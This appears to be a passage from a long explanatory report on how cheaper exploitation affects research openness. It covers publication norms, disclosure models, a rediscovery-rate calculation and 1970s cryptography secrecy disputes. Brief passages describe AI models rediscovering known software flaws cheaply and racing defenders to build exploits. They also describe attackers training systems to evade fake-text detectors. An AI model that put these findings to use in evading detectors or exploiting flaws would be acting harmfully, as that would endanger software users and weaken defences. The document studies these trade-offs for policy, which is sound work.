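# How rising exploitation risk affects openness in research communities

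## Openness in research and what counts as exploiting it

Openness in research is the practice of publishing findings, methods and data so that anyone may read, check and use them. In most academic fields, researchers think they ought to publish, and they think less of colleagues who do not. This shared expectation, the openness norm, comes under strain in fields whose findings can also do harm. A paper on how a cipher fails or how a virus spreads is useful both to people who want to protect others and to people who want to hurt them. Research that is meant to be beneficial but could also be used to cause serious harm is usually called dual-use research.

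One claim about dual-use fields is that once misusing published findings takes little money or skill, researchers start to withhold their findings and eventually expect one another to do so. Cryptography, biology and the study of software flaws have long enough histories to test this claim. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers now face the same choice about what to publish.

### Where the norm comes from

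*The Historical Origins of 'Open Science'* (David, 2008) dates the idea and practice of open science to the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, when European scholars broke with an older ethos of secrecy about nature's workings. *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’* traces the conditions for this change to court patronage. Political authority in late Renaissance Europe was fragmented, so scholars had more than one possible patron and could get better terms, including more autonomy.

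The National Academy of Sciences' *On Being a Scientist* recounts that Isaac Newton and other leading figures often avoided announcing discoveries for fear that someone else would claim them. Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society of London, found a way to make discoveries available while ensuring that the discoverers got credit. The norm of openness therefore rested early on an exchange in which scientists gave away their findings and received recognition for them.

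The sociologist Merton (1942) gave the classic statement of the norm in *The Normative Structure of Science*. He listed four values that scientists treat as binding: universalism (judging claims without regard to who makes them), disinterestedness, organised scepticism, and "communism", by which he meant common ownership. On his account, a finding is a product of social collaboration and belongs to the community, and secrecy is the "antithesis" of this norm. The discoverer's only property right in a finding is the right to recognition, which they can get only by publishing.

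Merton inferred the norm from what scientists did, wrote and condemned, rather than from a survey. His example is Henry Cavendish, who did not tell other scientists about important discoveries. People admired Cavendish's talent but disapproved of his silence, and the novelist Aldous Huxley found such a man "selfish and anti-social". This method can distinguish a norm from a habit, because people blame those who break a norm.

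Three decades later, Ian Mitroff of the University of Pittsburgh followed forty-two of the most prestigious scientists who studied the lunar rocks, over three and a half years, for *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974). His *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* describes four intensive interviews with each scientist, mostly between Apollo missions. He concluded that scientists also follow counter-norms, each the opposite of a norm on Merton's list. The counter-norm to common ownership is "solitariness". Under it, the discoverer's property rights expand to include protective control over the discovery, and secrecy becomes "a necessary moral act", according to Mitroff's table, reproduced in Gilmore's *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023). Mitroff thought that science needs this tension between norms and counter-norms.

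Mitroff's study is a poor basis for estimating how common secrecy is, because it covered only forty-two eminent people in one field and its central question was how firmly scientists cling to their favoured theories. Mitroff adds to Merton's account the possibility that researchers who withhold a finding believe they are right to do so.

Larger surveys find support for both openness and secrecy in the same populations. Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, analysed 2021 survey responses from 39,699 researchers, most of them in Europe. Only a small majority backed the ideal of openly sharing new findings with colleagues. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* summarises a survey of British academics who supported common ownership but also leaned towards secretiveness. In *Normative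 dissonance in science* (2007), American scientists with federal health funding judged that other scientists typically went against the norms more than they followed them, especially in competitive fields. So a field that turns secretive may be putting more weight on a norm its members already held rather than inventing a new one.

### What publication buys

Publication also has practical uses, which would give researchers reason to share even if nobody thought it a duty. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, list wider access to information, the detection of mistakes by outsiders, more reproducible results and faster progress. The losses show up when colleagues refuse. In a 2002 survey of academic life scientists by Campbell and colleagues, which Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory*, summarise, 28% of respondents reported that secretive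 behaviour had prevented them from verifying published research. Another 24% said it had slowed follow-on work, and 21% had abandoned a promising line of research because of it. (The groups may overlap.)

Scholars disagree about how much sharing depends on a sense of duty. The first team to reach a result gets all the credit, so each team has a reason to withhold its intermediate results, even though everyone would get there sooner by pooling them. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, explained the sharing norm as a kind of social contract that overcomes this problem. Heesen replies in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* with a game-theoretic model in which scientists who care only about credit will in many cases share anyway, without a contract or enforcement.

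If Heesen is right, a growing risk of misuse changes what researchers publish mainly when it changes what earns credit, for instance because journals start rejecting risky papers. If the norm of openness has moral force of its own, as Merton held, arguments about harm could change what researchers do even if the rewards stay the same.

### Exploitation, its cost, and rediscovery

Exploitation here means using a published finding, tool or dataset to cause harm or to defeat its purpose. Defeating its purpose may hurt nobody, as when a school publishes its exam questions in advance and pupils memorise the answers, so the exam no longer measures what they know. Exploitation cost is the money, time and skill needed to turn a finding into harm. Rediscovery happens when a second party finds the same thing without access to the first finder's work.

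| Field | Exploitation | Exploitation cost | Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | An eavesdropper uses a published attack on a cipher to read private messages | The computing time and mathematical skill that the attack demands | Two mathematicians find the same weakness without seeing each other's work |
| Biology | Someone follows a paper on transmission to make a virus more contagious | Equipment, materials and months of trained laboratory work | Two laboratories arrive separately at the same mutation |
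| Software | A criminal turns a published browser flaw into a program that takes over computers | The hours that a programmer or an automated tool needs to write the program | A second researcher finds the flaw while the first is waiting for a fix |

The danger of a finding depends on more than how easy it is to exploit. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) lists three factors that affect whether a capability leads to significant harm: whether malicious people are paying attention to it, what skills and resources they need to use it, and whether the return is high enough for them to keep using it. An attack that takes little skill and few resources may still go unused if it earns nothing. A finding can also help defenders more than attackers, so being easy to exploit does not by itself make it an information hazard, a risk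 that arises from the spread of true information.

Research can become easier to exploit even if nobody publishes anything new, because computers get cheaper, companies sell made-to-order DNA, and software now writes software. A paper that was harmless when it appeared may become dangerous years later. Wasil and colleagues argue that decisions under deep uncertainty should take into account that researchers can publish withheld work later but can't take back what they have published. This asymmetry is real but weaker than it looks. Someone else may make the same discovery and publish it, or use it in an attack, while the first researcher is still deliberating. Late publication also doesn't help people whom an earlier warning would have protected.

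Rediscovery is also the usual reason people doubt that restriction works at all, since withholding a finding achieves little if another group will soon find and release the same thing. Whittlestone and Ovadya accept this but add that even a short delay can make a substantial difference if defenders use it to prepare.

### Forms of restriction

Researchers who decide to hold something back have several ways to do it. From mildest to strictest, these are:

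1. **Embargo.** The finder tells those who can fix the problem, waits for a fixed period, and then tells the public.
2. **Redaction.** The authors publish the result and leave out the details that a reader would need to repeat it.
3. **Tiered access.** Only vetted users get the sensitive data, models or tools, with stricter vetting for riskier material.
4. **Non-publication.** The finders keep the work to themselves, and outsiders may never learn that it exists.
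5. **Classification.** A government restricts the finding by law to people it has cleared, whatever the finders would prefer.

The order is rough, because a ten-year embargo can deprive readers of more than cutting a paragraph does, and an embargo with no end date is the same as not publishing. Classification differs from the other four because the research community no longer makes the decision, so classification is weak evidence of what that community thinks.

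The first three forms also restrict different aspects of a release. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide any release into content, timing and distribution (who receives it). Redaction limits content, an embargo shifts timing, and tiered access narrows distribution. They also note that normal practice in AI research was never fully open on any of the three. Few laboratories always published complete running systems, and many papers lacked the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication. Whether a field has closed should therefore be judged against what its members used to release, because every field looks secretive when measured against perfect openness.

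### When to publish, and whether

A research community can change its norms about when to publish without changing its norms about whether to publish. Scientists delayed full disclosure long before anyone worried about misuse. Galileo and Robert Hooke announced discoveries as anagrams, scrambled strings of letters that showed when they had the idea without revealing it to rivals. Hong and Walsh, drawing on Merton's later work, add a nineteenth-century case in which the physicists Balfour Stewart and P. G. Tait printed an anagram in the journal *Nature* some months before the book that explained it. Stewart and Tait always intended to publish, but they wanted a few months' lead.

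Hong and Walsh compared national surveys of academic scientists in mathematics, physics and experimental biology from 1966 and 1998. The share who did not feel safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work rose from 49% to 72%, and among experimental biologists from 55% to 87%. But the question was about work in progress, and a scientist who tells nobody about an experiment may still publish all of it later. The surveys are therefore evidence that researchers became more guarded before publication, but not that they published less.

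Any test of how exploitation risk affects openness has to measure how much researchers publish separately from when they publish it. Counting withheld papers would miss a field that publishes everything a year late. If a field publishes promptly but cuts the methods section, measuring delay would miss the loss. Rising risk also doesn't necessarily lengthen delays, because researchers who expect attackers to find a flaw soon anyway may decide to warn people earlier.

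### The claim as a chain

The claim that cheaper exploitation closes research communities has four steps:

1. Exploitation cost falls.
2. Members of the community notice.
3. They change what they share, when, or with whom.
4. Others come to expect the change and to blame those who ignore it.

Each step can fail separately. Evidence against the first would show that the money, time and skill needed to cause harm stayed level while the field closed, or that one requirement became easier to meet while another, harder one still stopped most attackers.

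The second step leaves traces in editorials, conference arguments, policies and surveys. If these do not mention misuse, or mention it only after practice had changed, then awareness that misuse had become easier did not cause the change. Researchers might also change their practice because they wrongly believe misuse has become easier. That would support the claim that fear of misuse changes practice, which is weaker than the claim that an actual increase in the ease of misuse does.

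The evidence for the third step is researchers' behaviour: how many papers they withheld or cut, how long they waited to publish, and whom they gave access to. A community counts against the claim if it voices concern but publishes as before, or if it voices concern but becomes more open because its members conclude that defenders need the information more than attackers do.

The fourth step is the hardest to observe, but Merton's treatment of Cavendish provides a test. The norm has changed if colleagues now blame a researcher for publishing in full rather than for holding back. Many researchers can become more cautious without that change. If their restraint ends when an editor retires or a regulation lapses, they were complying with a rule while the old norm was still in place.

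### Rival causes of secrecy

A field can appear to satisfy every step and still have closed for some other reason. Secrecy rose between 1966 and 1998, for example, but misuse played no part in Hong and Walsh's explanation of the rise. The strongest predictor of secrecy in the 1998 data was worry that a rival would publish first, with an odds ratio of 2.2. Competition for credit is therefore a constant source of secrecy in any field, dangerous or not, and three other causes also need checking in every case.

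State control is the most visible of them. A government can classify a finding, forbid its export or fund research on the condition that it stays secret. Wartime loyalty can have some of the same effect without an order. Merton recalled that in 1914 scientists on both sides disparaged work from enemy countries that they would otherwise have judged on its merits. The test is whether researchers withheld findings when no law, contract or security agency required them to.

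Commercial advantage is harder to spot because it leads to the same restrictions as fear of misuse, including embargoes and redactions. In 1942, Merton noted that patent law conflicts with openness in science by treating an invention as private property, and he quoted a court ruling that the inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public." Some scientists, including Einstein, had patented their work to keep it available. By the 1990s, according to a survey that Hong and Walsh cite, 32% of sponsored research agreements at universities let the sponsor delay publication, and 58% let the sponsor delete information from papers before submission.

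The effect of business ties on individual researchers is less uniform. In Hong and Walsh's own analysis, industry funding was associated with much more secrecy (odds ratio 6.4), while collaboration with industry scientists was associated with less secrecy, though this result was less certain. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* reports that 12% of faculty members without industry relationships usually or always held back at professional conferences, compared with 19% of those who stood to gain personally from such a relationship.

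A company can also cite the risk of misuse when it withholds research to protect its lead. When the AI developer OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it cited "concerns about malicious applications", but some prominent researchers suspected a publicity strategy. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established review procedures partly so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. The stated reason is doubtful if a company withholds its most commercially valuable findings but publishes those that are easiest to misuse.

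The last rival cause, fear of blame or liability, is the closest to the claim itself because the researcher does have harm in mind. But the researcher is worried about being sued, prosecuted or named in the newspapers after the harm, and the chance of that may not match how likely the harm is. A researcher with this worry may withhold a hard-to-misuse finding because the manufacturer is likely to sue, and release a riskier one that nobody could trace back to them. If researchers publish freely once a law or a company's promise shields them from suits, while exploitation stays as easy as before, then fear of liability had kept them quiet.

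## Models of when publication helps attackers more than defenders

Easier exploitation makes a research community less open only if its members have some reason to think that withholding a finding will reduce harm. Publication can help defenders as well as attackers, and the balance is different for a browser flaw and for a virus. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have built models of that balance. In these models, some changes that make attacks easier are a reason to withhold a finding, and others are a reason to publish it sooner.

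### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced much of the vocabulary used on this subject. It defines information hazards as risks that come from spreading true information, and sorts them partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was an idea hazard, because a capable physicist could work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because attackers have many possible ways to do harm and pointing out the most promising ones shortens their search.

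These distinctions matter when authors decide how to restrict publication. Cutting the methods section of a paper deals with a data hazard but leaves the idea hazard in place, because readers still learn that the result is possible. Secrecy can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

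Bostrom catalogued harms without weighing them against benefits, and he thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. He also described a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions erode a fragile norm of truthful reporting. On that view, each justified act of withholding does harm beyond the loss of the paper, because it makes the next one easier to excuse.

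### What each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether publishing a piece of research will, on balance, increase or reduce deliberate misuse of it.

How much a paper adds to attackers' knowledge depends first on what they would have known without it, since they may discover the same thing themselves or learn it from other attackers. Researchers often also argue that another group will publish soon anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell them to disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible advice for setting a norm, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by saying that another group would. But it doesn't help predict what one group's silence will achieve, because the next group may publish regardless.

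Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment and years of training. Defensive work can help attackers too. For example, they can study the design of a detection system to learn how to evade it.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not skilled enough to discover it, a group in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." A new insight is most useful to near-experts, while working code is most useful to people with little skill. The weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that training produces, are most useful to people who could not afford the training.

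Shevlane and Dafoe assess how much publication helps defenders by asking whether they already knew of the problem and how many more people will work on it after reading about it. They also ask whether an effective defence exists, what it costs and how fast it can spread. Their comparison of fields depends mostly on these last three questions.

| Published knowledge | Does a defence exist? | Cost and spread |
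|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Programmers can often write it within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it |
| How to make a novel virus | Sometimes not: HIV had no vaccine in 2020 | Publication helps more if a treatment can follow within a reasonable time |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Yes, replacing the master-key system | Expensive, and someone has to change the locks by hand |
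| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against a nuclear bomb | A centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker |

The master-key case also shows how communities can disagree about whether to publish a finding. When Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published the method in 2003, locksmiths called him irresponsible. He was following the norm of his own field, where fixes are cheap, but the locksmiths had to deal with a flaw that was expensive to fix. Researchers can therefore bring a norm into a field where the reasons for it no longer hold.

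Even in software, publication may be losing some of its advantage for defenders. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that automation has made flaws so easy to find that the main problem is now known flaws that companies have not fixed. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company as a network of connected systems with a limited capacity for repairs. In the model, when reports arrive faster than staff can handle them, staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones, and the backlog leaves more systems open to attack. Publishing another flaw does little for defenders in that position, even if a patch would be easy to write.

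### Why lessons from software may not fit AI

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after the dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI called its staged release of the model "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from software security. Its critics also drew on ideas from that field. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and released it, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of the students objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, while the delay before disclosing a software flaw is often about one month.

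Shevlane and Dafoe accept that arguments for disclosure often make sense for software, where knowledge of a flaw leads quickly to a patch. They doubt that the same is true of AI misuse, because so much of it exploits ordinary social interaction. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The vulnerability was that people recognise one another by voice, which a patch cannot fix.

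Automated detection is the usual reply, but Shevlane and Dafoe see two problems with it. First, attackers can train a system to evade a detector. When the Grover team filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Second, even a detector that works may be impractical. Catching fake voices, for example, might mean monitoring people's calls and flagging many innocent ones.

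They also doubt that publication would help attackers and defenders equally. Large technology companies that defend their own platforms employ many AI researchers and could probably find the relevant insight themselves, while many attackers could not. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security.

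That conclusion covers only the effects of publication on security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out all of publication's other benefits, including scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a negative balance does not by itself justify withholding research. Their argument also depends on what the AI attacks. A system that finds flaws in software attacks something programmers can patch, so by their criteria it belongs closer to the software row than to the fake telephone call.

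### When secrecy works

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) presents an earlier and simpler model that explains why whole professions disagree about secrecy. It starts from the conflict between the saying among computer security experts that there is "no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships." The model classifies situations by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

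| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

An army that publishes a map of its minefields helps the enemy and learns nothing in return. It also knows who its soldiers are and can order them to improve a defence, so it doesn't need to tell the public. The makers of widely used software don't know most of the people who depend on it and can't give them orders, so a public announcement may be the only way to reach them. Swire concludes that both slogans, "loose lips sink ships" and "there is no security through obscurity", are often wrong.

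Swire argued that whether secrecy helps defenders depends in large part on how often an attacker can try. A hidden defence works best the first time someone attacks it. Hackers can easily attack a firewall or a mass-market program again and again, learning something from each failure, so they soon discover whatever its makers were hiding. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* adds that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless.

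The open-source case for disclosure assumes that disclosure hardly helps attackers, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. Swire thought that one or more of these assumptions often fails, so secrecy is useful more often than open-source advocates admit. Even so, when attacks become easier because attackers can probe a system with little effort, the case for secrecy weakens. The claim that easier exploitation leads to restriction does not account for this.

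### Cheaper use and cheaper rediscovery

Exploitation can become easier because a finding is easier to use or because it is easier to rediscover. Suppose that copying a master key by the published method once took a machine shop and now takes a home printer. More readers of the paper can do harm with it, so its author has more reason to withhold it. But if a phone app can work out the method from a photograph of a lock, anyone with the app can learn the method even if the author withholds it.

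Let r be the expected number of times a flaw is rediscovered each year, and assume that rediscoveries happen independently and at a steady rate. The chance of at least one within T days is 1 − exp(−rT/365). If no fix ever comes, the flaw stays secret for 1/r years on average. Researchers have tried to measure r for real software flaws, as in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, but the two rates in this table are only illustrations.

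| Rediscoveries a year (r) | Chance within 30 days | Chance within 90 days | Average life of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.5% | 1.5% | about 17 years |
| 6 | 39% | 77% | about 2 months |

If a researcher gives a software company 90 days to write a patch, someone else is very unlikely to find the flaw in that time at the low rate, but probably will at the high rate. Cutting the embargo to 30 days halves the risk but leaves users exposed if the company needs 60 days to write the patch. Leading vulnerability researchers shortened their embargoes in 2026.

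Where no fix exists, withholding a finding prevents more harm if the finding is easier to use, but less if it is easier to rediscover. Suppose that a finding, once it is out, causes h units of harm a year, and that others would rediscover it at a rate of r per year. Withholding it prevents h/r units on average. If h is 1 and r is 0.06, that is about 17 units. If the finding becomes ten times as harmful because it is easier to use, withholding it prevents about 167 units. But if rediscovery also becomes a hundred times as frequent, the figure drops to about 1.7, a tenth of the original amount.

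These calculations count every rediscoverer as an attacker, which overstates the risk. If only one in ten is hostile, then six rediscoveries a year include an average of 0.6 hostile ones, and the chance of a hostile rediscovery within 90 days is about 14% rather than 77%. The calculations also assume a steady rate of rediscovery, which understates the risk when many people get the same new tool on the same day, because they may all find the same flaw that week.

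There is some direct evidence that rediscovery can be cheap. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three AI models on six known flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, for a total of about $61, or $12 per success. The other two models succeeded once between them. These results don't give a value for r, because every task was known to contain a flaw, and r also depends on how many people are looking and where.

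### When both sides get faster

AI tools tend to lower both costs at once, and they help defenders too. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) set out three conditions under which delaying disclosure works, and argue that AI is weakening all of them. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the software company must be able to patch it before anyone rediscovers it, and users must install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to the flaw.

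In one model, an attacker and a defender race each other. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, a working program that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Each side gets one attempt at one step per week, and a better AI model raises the chance of success.

For a single flaw, the estimated success rates imply that with GPT-4o, the oldest AI model considered, an attacker needs about 39 weeks on average to build an exploit and a defender needs about 35 to release a patch. With Mythos Preview, the attacker finishes first on average, taking about 7 weeks while the defender takes about 10.

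In the full game, giving both sides better models raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely improved the defenders' score, from −13.79 to −13.22, where zero would mean no losses. Giving the newest model to defenders alone improved their score to −9.47 and cut the frequency of attacks to 0.26. Being ahead of attackers therefore protected defenders, but a general improvement in tools did not put them ahead.

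The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the success rates are guesses by five simulated experts, all run on an AI model. The direction of the result is easier to believe, because it follows largely from the defender having more steps to complete, especially the wait for users, which better AI models do not shorten in this game.

Landolt and colleagues also draw on an earlier result about disclosure that is consistent with the calculations about rediscovery. Announcing a flaw leaves people better off only if unknown flaws are so easy to find that attackers would strike anyway, and if enough users still install the patch.

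### The unilateralist's curse

Often several people have the same finding and any one of them can publish it, whereas the models so far assume that one researcher decides. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such groups publish too much even when every member wants only the common good.

Suppose that publishing a finding would do slightly more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Five laboratories have it, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of that value:

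- Laboratory A: −2.1
- Laboratory B: −1.6
- Laboratory C: −0.9
- Laboratory D: −0.7
- Laboratory E: +0.3

The laboratories' estimates average −1, so as a group they have judged correctly, and they would vote four to one against publication. But laboratory E thinks publication would do good and can publish alone, so the most optimistic laboratory decides for all five.

If each holder has a probability p of wrongly judging publication to be good, the chance that at least one of N holders publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the true value of publication is −1 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance of publication is then about 50% with four holders and 82% with ten.

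Easier rediscovery makes this problem worse because it raises N, the number of people who hold a finding. It also makes the remedies harder to apply. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that holders share their reasoning, take a vote, or require a stronger case for publication as N grows. In one version of their model, a holder should publish only if the estimated value is above 0.54 when there are two holders, or above 1 when there are four. But people who rediscover a finding independently may not know that the others exist, in which case they cannot vote and can only guess at N.

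The unilateralist's curse depends on holders acting on their own first impressions. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* models what happens if they think one step further. A holder might reason that their decision matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others have probably seen something the holder missed. The essay takes 15 holders whose impressions are right 75% of the time. At equilibrium, a holder with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of only about 15%. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their first impression, but a beneficial paper goes unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would get either kind wrong less than 2% of the time, which is a strong argument for holders to confer where they can.

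The curse also works in reverse. If any one of several reviewers can block a paper, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and the group withholds too much. A field that responds to reckless publication by giving reviewers vetoes may therefore become too secretive instead.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone.

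*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further, arguing that pressure to conform is still strong, so people who want to stop a publication should point to a specific harm instead of a general rule against acting alone. It also accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that the curse matters less where institutions already catch mistakes. A chemist who is too hopeful about a malaria drug does little damage because years of safety testing follow, whereas no comparable check follows the publication of a dangerous finding. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Most dual-use research worth debating falls into at least one of these categories.

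### Unknown rates, commercial motives and divided defenders

All of these models need numbers that researchers seldom have. The case for withholding nearly vanishes as r rises from 0.06 to 6, yet someone who has just found a flaw can't observe how many others have found it and kept quiet. For very rare disasters, as Armstrong points out, data are so scarce that estimates depend mostly on the model, and holders will disagree even more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI can shift the balance between attackers and defenders, sometimes unpredictably. The models are more useful for identifying which quantity people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

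Many of these models also assume that the decision-maker cares only about security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* adds the desire to beat competitors, which can favour secrecy, as with trade secrets, or openness, as when an open standard attracts customers. Either choice may differ from what security requires. Kannan and Telang include a profit motive in their model of who should handle reports of software flaws. In this model, a private firm that passes warnings to its paying clients almost always serves society worse than a public clearing house, because the firm has an incentive to leak information about the flaws.

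Landolt and colleagues include a commercial motive, since the AI laboratory in their game loses money for every week it holds a model back. In the case they study most closely, the best policy is to give defenders about 168 days of exclusive access. But nobody outside a laboratory can observe what delay costs it, so they chose a cost from the range in which the decision is not trivial, and a higher cost would shorten the defenders' head start.

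Finally, "the defender" is usually several parties who want different things. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, the software company typically patches later than is best for society, so it is better for a public body to set a shorter deadline than the company would like. The threat of publication then protects users from the company's slowness. A model that treats the company and its users as one defender leaves out this benefit.

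Publication also affects some users differently from others. *Network Security* points out that announcing a flaw along with its patch protects only the customers who install the patch, but helps hackers work out what the flaw was. A bank that updates its computers overnight gains from the announcement, while a hospital that cannot switch off its old machines long enough to update them may be worse off than if nothing had been announced.

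## Cryptography from the secrecy disputes of the 1970s to the withheld attacks of 2026

Until 2026, cryptography was a clear counterexample to the claim that a research field becomes less open as exploitation gets cheaper. Between 1977 and 1998, the estimated price of a machine that could break the main American civilian cipher fell from about $20 million to under $250,000. Over the same years, academic cryptographers built an open research field and published attacks as readily as new ciphers. The US government tried to restrict them and mostly failed. In late 2026, two AI companies found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet and kept their methods secret.

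### A secret field becomes public

Until the 1970s, governments employed most cryptographers and kept their work secret. The Allies hid their wartime success against the German Enigma machine for nearly thirty years after 1945. In the United States, the work belonged mainly to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*. Older ciphers required the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance, which is easier for an embassy than for two strangers on a computer network. Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which each person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another secret for unlocking them. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of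 Technology (MIT) found a practical version, RSA, which is secure only as long as very large numbers are hard to factor.

Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already discovered both public-key cryptography and RSA in secret. James Ellis proposed public-key cryptography in 1970, and Clifford Cocks found a method equivalent to RSA in 1973. Secrecy kept Cocks's method from the public for about four years, until outside researchers rediscovered it, though GCHQ did not admit the earlier work until 1997. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general attack on ciphers, stayed secret longer. IBM's designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977, knew of the attack by 1974 but said nothing after talks with the NSA. Eli Biham and Shamir published it independently in 1990. Two cases are too few to estimate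 a rate, but they suggest that when few people outside government were looking, withholding a discovery could keep it from the public for years.

### The government's objections

In 1977, while the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was preparing a symposium that included several papers on cryptography, Joseph Meyer sent a letter warning that the speakers might be breaking the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only a home address but worked for the NSA, according to Wallerstein (1982) in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*.

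Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. He conceded that secrecy had served the Allies well in the 1940s but argued that businesses now needed encryption too. The symposium went ahead, and faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would support them in court. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

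The Patent Office had stronger legal powers to impose secrecy. In 1978 it ordered George Davida, an engineering professor in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused an uproar, and the government lifted them within the year.

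The next dispute was over research funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic research, had agreed in 1977 to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but it would not accept a negative recommendation without reasons. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest, stating that publishing the probable results openly would seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested that both researchers apply to it for funding instead.

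Landau wrote in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that mathematicians had been free from government control until the cryptography dispute, whereas physicists had lost that freedom at Los Alamos and biologists had lost it in 1976, when federal rules on recombinant DNA arrived.

The NSF funded both researchers anyway. Adleman's grant required him to show the NSF any result that might need classification and to wait up to sixty days before publishing. MIT objected to that wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a change. According to Wallerstein, MIT thought the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

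### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered compulsory NSA review of every cryptography paper before publication. They rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge whether the secrecy was necessary.

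They proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the result. Only Davida dissented, fearing that a voluntary system would become compulsory and that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems.

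By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It found national security implications in two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended, but doesn't describe what the authors changed. That count may understate how many papers worried the agency, because authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit. The NSA also feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip past a system that reviewed manuscripts only when journals were already considering them.

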